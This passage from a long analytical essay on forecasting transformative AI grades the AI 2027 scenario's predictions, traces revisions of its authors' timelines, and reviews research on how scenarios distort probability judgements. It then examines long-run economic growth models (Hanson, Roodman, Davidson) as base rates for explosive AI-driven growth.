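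In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The authors reply that people have to make some assumption about timing anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess how soon AI will do most legal work, and the authors argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. They are right that a 30 per cent chance is high enough to prepare for. But a calculation whose answer moves by 27 months when it is corrected cannot support much confidence in any particular year.

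The model that replaced it in December 2025 was also sensitive to guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable numbers in the new model. Changing the one that controls whether doublings get easier could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The first grades

The story made predictions that people could check, whatever the faults of the models. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July as more data came in. Three of the predictions show how much the results varied.

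| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast in AI 2027. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72 to 74.5 per cent, well short of the predicted 85. Total computing power grew roughly as predicted, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released before AI 2027 was published.

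The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule. It was 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the team's published graph, which contained an error. Most readers saw the graph and never ran the model, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the team told the public.

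A pace can be converted into dates by dividing the story's timetable by it:

real months since April 2025 = story months since April 2025 ÷ pace

The story's takeoff lasts all of 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would start after 28 months and end after 44, running from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they adjusted the 65 per cent range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

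This conversion assumes a constant pace, but in the story, progress accelerates once AI does the research. The most relevant measure is therefore "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of AI developers, and it was well behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the start of the story. Strong revenue could raise the average even with little sign of the acceleration that the takeoff depends on.

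When the AI Futures Project reviewed the story again in August 2026, it put quantitative progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Other predictions can't be scored by pace. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. In the story, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and made computing power a high priority, and the group saw no sign of either. The story was nearly right about the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones, predicting six months when it was actually about seven. A government planning its policy towards China would learn more from these two results than from any average.

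### The forecasts lengthen, then shorten

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April 2025, Lifland gave 2030 for the superhuman coder. By the end of that year, his median for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was mid-2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Most of the shift to later dates came from a new forecasting model, not from events in the world. The main reason was the model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated programming.

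Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved to mid-2028.

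In August, the team added two ways of forecasting the same milestone, one based on uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a simple version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain over working without AI must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the milestone arrives in May 2028.

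Kokotajlo was struck that all three full methods gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Kokotajlo's overall median was now November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

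### The November evidence

METR studied internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

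Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. That was five months ahead of the story, although AI's effect on research speed had been one of the story's worst results in the earlier grading. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent. The authors all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

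Some of these forecasts were simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028. The team also reran its old model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But keeping a small minority of simulations does not fix a model that assigned the evidence such a low probability, and the team could not say with any confidence why the model had been wrong. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

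On 20 November METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Over those 20 months, steady doubling every 4.5 months would have multiplied the time horizon by about 22, and the faster curve that titotal criticised by about 48. The actual increase was about 27-fold, closer to steady doubling. The comparison is rough, because METR has since introduced harder tasks and the original model used an 80 per cent success rate.

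Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but thinks people have drawn too much from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that such a system would quickly surpass experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. METR's report does not address that doubt. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Other sceptics expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, however fast the laboratories progress.

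The November figures support the claim that AI can substantially speed up AI research. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether this process leads to superintelligence within a year, which is still a matter of theory and which nobody can grade yet.

### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes much to "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It predicted that AI models would reason in steps before answering, that developers would get better results by using more computing power for each answer, that the United States would impose sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. The scenario also got many things wrong. For example, AI propaganda has so far been less effective than it suggested.

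Kokotajlo says the 2021 scenario came almost entirely from intuition, so its success is a reason to take his judgement seriously but provides little evidence about the models he and his colleagues have built since. It is also one scenario by one person, and people might not remember it if it had done badly. Because it stopped in 2026, it did not cover a takeoff. The grades for AI 2027 have the same limitation so far, since they cover only the part of the story in which people still do most of the research.

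### A plan instead of a prediction

In July 2026 the group published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China take decisive action, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the plan plausible enough to aim for but does not predict that it will happen. In Voros's terms it is a preferable future, whereas AI 2027 was an attempt to describe a probable one.

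The plan makes claims that could turn out to be wrong, including that the two governments could agree on such a policy and that the policy would delay superintelligence by ten years. Whether governments follow the plan doesn't show whether it was good advice, because they may ignore good advice. One reader objected that the plan did not address whether the American government might take over the AI companies. The plan also assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If the group's November forecasts are right, governments have much less time to act than the plan allows.

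## Experiments on how scenarios change probability judgements

Detail can make a scenario such as AI 2027 more believable while making it less likely to come true. Psychologists have measured this effect since the early 1980s, sometimes in professional forecasters. They have also tested whether people judge the future better after working through several scenarios. Scenario consultants usually promise this benefit because imagining unfamiliar futures should reduce overconfidence. In the best-known test, the exercise led many experts to make a different error, giving the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

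### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. In its first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he sets two tests for a good judge. The first is accuracy, and the second is coherence, which means that a person's beliefs are consistent with one another and change in response to evidence. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of a dry day fails the second test whatever the weather, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent.

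Tetlock sorted his experts into Isaiah Berlin's hedgehogs, who know one big thing and try to explain everything with it, and foxes, who know many small things, borrow from several schools of thought and put up with contradictions. Through most of the book, the foxes forecast better. One might expect a scenario exercise to help hedgehogs most, since it makes them consider possibilities they would normally dismiss.

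Tetlock ran such exercises on two subjects, the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, experts first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up. Tetlock then divided the broad outcomes into many narrower ones, and the experts gave a probability for each. The narrower outcomes combined the separatist party's success at elections, the result of a referendum in Quebec, the state of the economy and the bitterness of the dispute. In one, for example, Quebec leaves during a recession after an angry campaign.

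The branches covered the same futures as the basic question, so their probabilities should also have added up to one. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 for the basic question, but to 1.58 on average for the branches. The foxes' branch probabilities added up to 2.09.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), notes that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that scenarios of change gained more probability than scenarios in which things stayed the same. A specialist on Canada knows enough to see how each scenario could come about, and a fox is willing to take it seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit their theories, and so avoided much of the error.

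The experts also raised their probabilities for events that then failed to happen. This evidence about accuracy is weaker than the evidence about coherence, because it comes from only two topics and one of them was a close call. The separatists lost Quebec's 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. If they had won and the country had split, the foxes' higher probabilities would have looked accurate, though a total of 1.58 is wrong under any outcome.

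### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already found a related error among professional forecasters. Their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describes an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

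An invasion and a suspension of relations together cannot be more probable than a suspension alone, because the combination requires both events. But the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two together. Psychologists call the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy.

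Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none gave contradictory answers. This is close to how people encounter scenarios in practice, since someone who reads a detailed account of a diplomatic crisis rarely has a bare version to compare it with.

The same thing happened when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 245 Canadian students. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The gap was also fairly small for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which seemed more likely when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who read about falling consumption think of high prices anyway. If so, a scenario changes people's estimates most when it supplies a cause they had not thought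 of.

Another of their experiments shows how much the causal link matters. They asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58 per cent chose it. When the age described a second, unrelated man, only 29 per cent made the error. Tversky and Kahneman think people naturally consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this probability, which is usually high, raises people's estimate for the cause and effect together.

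### How splitting an event raises its probability

The conjunction fallacy explains why one branch can look too likely. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers an explanation for why Tetlock's totals also depend on the number of branches. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

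In their theory, each description has a level of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is:

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Suppose an expert's support is 3 for "Canada breaks up" and 7 for "Canada stays together". The judged chance of a break-up is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 per cent. A consultant then divides the break-up into three routes: a referendum in Quebec, a constitutional deadlock and a revolt by the western provinces. Each route brings different evidence to mind and has a support of 2, for a total of 6. The judged chance of a break-up is now 6 ÷ 13, or 46 per cent, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

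The probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent when the expert judges each route separately. If the vague alternative "anything else" has a support of 8, each route gets 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 per cent. The three routes add up to 60 per cent and staying together still gets 70 per cent, so the total is 130 per cent.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people simply take a detailed list as a hint from the experimenter. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit could not be taken as a hint, but the percentages for the various digits still added up to more than 100.

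The theory does not fit every case. It implies that when a question has only two possible answers, people's probabilities for them will add up to one. In the experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below one. So splitting an event tends to inflate its probability, but other influences can push the total down.

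### Ten likely steps

A simple multiplication is the usual defence against a persuasive story. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is:

0.8 × 0.8 × … (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A reader could find every step in a ten-step path convincing and still expect the path to fail about nine times in ten. For the whole path to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely. AI 2027 has many more than ten steps.

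The 11 per cent is the probability of that path alone, and many other paths may lead to the same outcome. If there were five paths, each with an 11 per cent chance, and no two could happen together, the outcome would have a 55 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to underrate outcomes that can come about in many individually unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A plan with ten parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, fails about 40 per cent of the time, but no single story of how it fails is compelling.

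Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also compounds any excess caution in them. If the right figure for each of ten steps is 90 per cent, the whole path has a 35 per cent chance, but a forecaster who puts each step at 80 per cent will get 11 per cent. People may also forget that each figure should assume the earlier steps have happened. Quebec's secession may look unlikely today, but it would look much more likely if Quebec had voted to leave and the federal government had accepted the result. A sceptic who wants a lower number can also divide the story into more steps.

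The calculation is therefore a good argument against insisting that events will unfold in one particular way. It is little help in judging whether AI will transform the economy by any route, so a forecaster has to estimate that probability directly, for instance from a base rate.

### Evidence that scenarios help

If people give vivid futures too much probability and unimagined ones too little, scenarios might improve their judgement by bringing neglected futures to mind. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, tested this in experiments published in 1993. Two of them measured confidence ranges, such as a manager's estimate that next year's sales will almost certainly fall between 90 and 110 million pounds. Such ranges are typically too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than people expect. Two others measured whether people's beliefs were coherent.

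Schoemaker concluded that scenario planning probably works by setting one bias against another. Someone who has pictured a collapse in sales in detail overestimates its likelihood, and this widens a range of estimates that was too narrow. Tetlock's foxes were already open to unusual outcomes and had less overconfidence to correct, so the same effect could have led them to overestimate the likelihood of those outcomes. The hedgehogs most needed to widen their ranges, but they resisted doing so. Collins therefore suggests that the exercise may have had little value for either group.

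Other researchers have not reliably reproduced the benefit. Phadnis (2014) found only three earlier experiments on scenario planning, all with students. Two, Schoemaker's and one by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996, reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios raise or lower confidence. Phadnis reported three field studies in which experts used scenarios to evaluate real long-term investments in American transport. Using several scenarios had no uniform effect on the experts' judgement.

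The number and variety of the scenarios may explain part of the conflict. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, accept that building a scenario can make people overconfident about what will happen, and recommend several plausible stories with different causal chains. But they also cite other researchers' warning that a team may build all its scenarios from what it already believes. In practice, participants keep returning to familiar economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates. If a finance department writes four scenarios about interest rates, it may only become more convinced that interest rates are what matters.

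The largest of these experiments, reported in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), had a more favourable result. It tested 252 graduate management students for the framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on the wording of the same facts. For instance, they may back a rescue plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan when it is described as losing 400. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves and may have felt better about their decisions without making better ones.

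Scenario planning can also help people remember what they used to think. Experts tend to recall having given higher probabilities to whatever then happened. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about actual past conditions moved the recollections of Tetlock's experts part of the way back to their real forecasts. When the exercises asked them to imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100 per cent, and the foxes' totals were again the furthest over.

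Much has been written about scenario planning, including a 2023 review of the existing reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, *Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness*, but good evidence that it works is much scarcer. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely provides robust evidence. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a systematic review, rates the research high on practical relevance and low on rigour. Nobody appears to have shown in a controlled test that organisations using scenarios make decisions that turn out better, and such a test would take years.

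### Which corrections work

The obvious remedy for probabilities that total 1.58 is to have people revise them until they add up to one. Consultants often end scenario exercises this way, and Tetlock's experts did the same. This made their probabilities coherent again but did not restore their accuracy. Hedgehogs tended to return to their initial probabilities, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given the branches. By Collins's account, the foxes' final forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

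In the invented Canadian example, the expert began with a 30 per cent chance of a break-up and ended with 60 per cent for a break-up and 70 per cent for staying together. Dividing both by 1.3 makes them add up to 100 per cent, but the chance of a break-up is then 46 per cent. That is still 16 points higher than the expert's first estimate, and the increase came only from splitting one side of the question.

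A better correction would be to describe scenarios for both outcomes. Tversky and Koehler found that people lower their estimate of an event when someone spells out the alternatives to it. A consultant who describes three ways for Canada to break up should therefore also describe three ways for it to stay together, such as a new constitutional deal, a narrow defeat for the separatists, or years of quarrelling without a vote. This takes some effort, because uneventful stories are dull to write and easy to forget. The probabilities might still not add up to one, so the experts would need to check the total.

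Training seems to help as well. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training against common biases made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than an untrained group over a four-year series of tournaments. This improvement can't be attributed to scenarios alone because, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*, some forecasters learned to develop scenarios and others learned to reason with probabilities. Even the scenario training taught people to make the probabilities of their options add up to 100 per cent, as well as to examine their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases.

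Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to judge its probability. A planning team can guard against this by writing down its probability estimates, with a base rate if there is one, before it starts on the scenarios. If its estimate for a break-up then rises from 30 to 46 per cent, someone should be able to name what the team learned. A route to secession that nobody had considered would be a good reason to raise the estimate. If the team has only split one outcome into three, it should go back to 30 per cent. Tetlock did not give up on scenarios, and *A better crystal ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining them with forecasts that people can score.

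## Past economic growth and technological jumps as a guide

Forecasters need a record of comparable events to estimate a base rate for transformative AI. The longest such record is the size of the world economy, whose growth rate changed with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Researchers extrapolating this record have projected either an economy that doubles in two weeks or one that becomes infinite around 2047. A second record, of sudden jumps in individual technologies, can help forecasters judge whether AI itself will improve smoothly.

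### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 paper that the economist Robin Hanson revised in 2000, divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Nobody measured output in early periods, so the early figures come from population estimates. Until about two centuries ago most people lived near subsistence, so output was roughly proportional to population. The economic historian Brad De Long had used this relationship to estimate output. Hanson kept De Long's series back to 10,000 BC and added two older figures, the earliest based on about 10,000 people two million years ago. He then fitted three modes to the resulting 54 points.

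| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Farming replaced foraging fairly abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was much slower. In Hanson's formula, industry does not overtake the older economy until 2020.

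If a fourth mode arrived and repeated one of the earlier speed-ups, the new doubling time would be:

6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days

6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days

Even at the slower of these rates, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson thinks another mode is possible because each mode may need a minimum scale. Econlib (2004) quotes his suggestion that farming had to wait until foragers were dense enough, and industry until there were enough farmers. One candidate for the next mode is an economy in which computers replace most human labour. Hanson later described a version of this in *The Age of Em*.

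Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode will arrive are much less precise than his estimates of how fast it will grow. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as the foraging or farming mode, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also refitted the formula using only data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020, and so predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold.

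The speeds are also less certain than they look. Hanson found that a simpler formula, which adds four modes together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. Under that formula, the next doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. Whether the forecast is weeks or years therefore depends on the choice of formula, which the data hardly constrain.

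Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time either. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and his formula treated this as the middle of a long acceleration. The formula implied a doubling time of about 12.5 years by 2020, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Dividing 19 years by the same two speed-ups gives a doubling time of four to seven weeks for the next mode. That would still be extraordinary, but the acceleration his formula predicted within the present mode has not happened. In a later abstract, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

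### A formula that reaches infinity

The agricultural and industrial revolutions could also be bumps on a single accelerating curve. Roodman (2020) tested this idea for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The estimate for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, calculated as four million people at $400 each, and the estimate for 2019 is $73.6 trillion.

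The core of the model is one equation:

g = aY^B

Here *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is the size of the economy and *a* is a constant. *B* determines how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is always *a*, and the economy doubles at regular intervals. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate then rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 32 per cent less time. If one doubling takes ten years, that one and all later ones together take:

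10 × (1 + 0.68 + 0.47 + …) ≈ 32 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 32 years, as with the faster curve in AI 2027. This happens for any positive *B*, because each doubling takes a fixed proportion less time than the last. The curve reaches infinity in 1 ÷ (*B* × *g*) years, which is about 45 years for an economy growing at 4 per cent with *B* at 0.55.

Roodman's economic explanation is that people can invest in technology as well as in labour and capital. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of one. Over a generation, investment raises every input to two. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises every input from two to six and output ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output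 would have risen only to two and then to four.

History also includes plagues and wars, so Roodman added random shocks and ran the model forward from 2019 thousands of times. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

An infinite economy is impossible, so the formula must fail before then. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the formula leaves out something that matters only when growth is fast. New ideas take time to spread, for example, and growth uses up natural resources. When he added resource depletion to the model, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could either explode or collapse. It therefore makes sense to ignore the date and ask how far growth could accelerate before the formula fails, although the formula itself does not give that limit.

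The most famous date of this kind passed three weeks ago. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve, with *B* at about 1, to estimates of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that their equation had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to intervene. A historian interviewed by Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the curve's projections remained fairly accurate until about 1993. It then failed because people chose to have fewer children, which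 the equation did not allow for.

Curves fitted to economic output have had similar problems. The one Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows that the date depends heavily on the period used. Extrapolating growth from 500 to 1000 AD gives a date of about 2100, while extrapolating growth from 1300 to 1950 gives one in the late twentieth century.

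Roodman's model already looks too fast. The smooth version of its formula, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but growth had averaged 3.7 per cent since 2000. Roodman found the same problem when he fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, whereas the four since 1990 were all low. If growth had followed one curve with random bumps, the results would have been scattered evenly. The run of high results suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break in the trend, as Hanson's modes imply.

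### How much of the record is guesswork

The evidence that growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution depends on figures that nobody can check. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined a widely used series by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, its estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found very little evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off change fits the facts at least as well. If he is right, forecasters can't extrapolate from a ten-thousand-year trend of accelerating growth, because there wasn't one.

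The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that if the world population grew fivefold between 1 AD and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it about 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But Christiano conceded that the argument is fragile. If the estimate for 1 AD is too low and the population only doubled between 1 AD and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible and requires no acceleration. In his view, discarding the bad data weakens the case for a smooth curve but does not strengthen the case for separate modes.

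In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 put *B* between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes both steady growth and values that would eventually produce an explosion, so the ancient figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

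Archaeology provides a partial check that doesn't depend on population estimates. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says his modes imply a gradual acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites excavations in Jordan of a 20,000-year-old settlement full of artefacts typical of much later sites. This is evidence against a sudden revolution, but it doesn't favour Hanson's account over Roodman's, because a single accelerating curve would also produce early and gradual beginnings.

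Even with better data, there would be far fewer cases than Flyvbjerg's method calls for. Hanson has two speed-ups, or three if one accepts his comparison of foraging with the earlier growth of animal brains. That is too few to establish how large the next speed-up will be, or that there will be one. Christiano more modestly thinks that history moves a reasonable person from expecting the future to resemble the recent past to "maybe, maybe not", and that anyone who wants a better answer has to look at the technology. That seems about right. The record gives us good reason not to dismiss much faster growth as unprecedented, but it is a poor basis for predicting when such growth will start or how quickly the economy will double.

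### Davidson and the century of steady growth

The best-measured part of the record shows steady growth, with output per person in the United States rising by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the introduction of electricity, cars and computers. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether this record rules out explosive growth by 2100, defined as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate the world economy would double in less than three years.

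Tom Davidson contrasts the recent steady trend in economic growth with the long-run acceleration. World growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so by naive extrapolation growth would reach 30 per cent within decades. In Roodman's model, growth first reaches that rate in 2043. Economists who expect steady growth and those who expect an explosion can both claim to be extrapolating, because the result depends on the starting date they choose.

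Davidson answers this by explaining why the long trend stopped. Before about 1880, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. Then, in the richest countries, families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. More output now made people richer instead of increasing their number, which ended the feedback loop. An AI system that could do any job would restore the loop, because a company can spend its profits on more AI systems, which then produce more output and more ideas. On this account, one should expect a century of steady growth between the fall in birth rates and the arrival of a substitute for workers.

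Some independent evidence supports the first half of this story. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BC, and found that the larger a region's population had been at the start, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Economists also knew about the slowdown when they built these theories, so it is only weak evidence for them. And once Davidson relies on what AI would do to the loop, he is predicting from a causal theory of growth rather than taking the outside view, and history serves mainly to make that theory credible.

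One objection to predictions of 30 per cent annual growth is that the world has never experienced anything close to it. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have led people before 1400 to rule out growth of 0.3 per cent, and people before 1900 to rule out 3 per cent. He has a weaker answer to expert forecasts. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year to 2100. He points out that the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not mention advanced AI.

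Other critics attack the mathematics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from a "knife edge" in the models, in which growth fades if the returns to investment are slightly too low and output races to infinity if they are slightly too high. The objection is fair, but Davidson found that most models of steady growth also need a parameter to have exactly the right value. This is partly why he considers both explosion and stagnation plausible, and why he expects growth without advanced AI to slow as the supply of new researchers does. A more practical worry, which economists have modelled in detail, is that one essential task machines cannot do might hold back everything else.

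Davidson gives more than a 30 per cent chance that sufficiently capable AI will arrive in time and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2100. The first figure now looks low. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to match the best AI researchers in 2027. Davidson requires a broader range of abilities, but that date leaves more than 70 years for AI to gain the other abilities. Raising the first figure to 80 per cent and keeping the second gives about 27 per cent. Nothing has yet tested the second figure in the same way, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

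### Sudden jumps in technology

Growth could accelerate over decades whether AI improved smoothly or in leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, collected historical trends in technology to see how often they had jumped. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 of these trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

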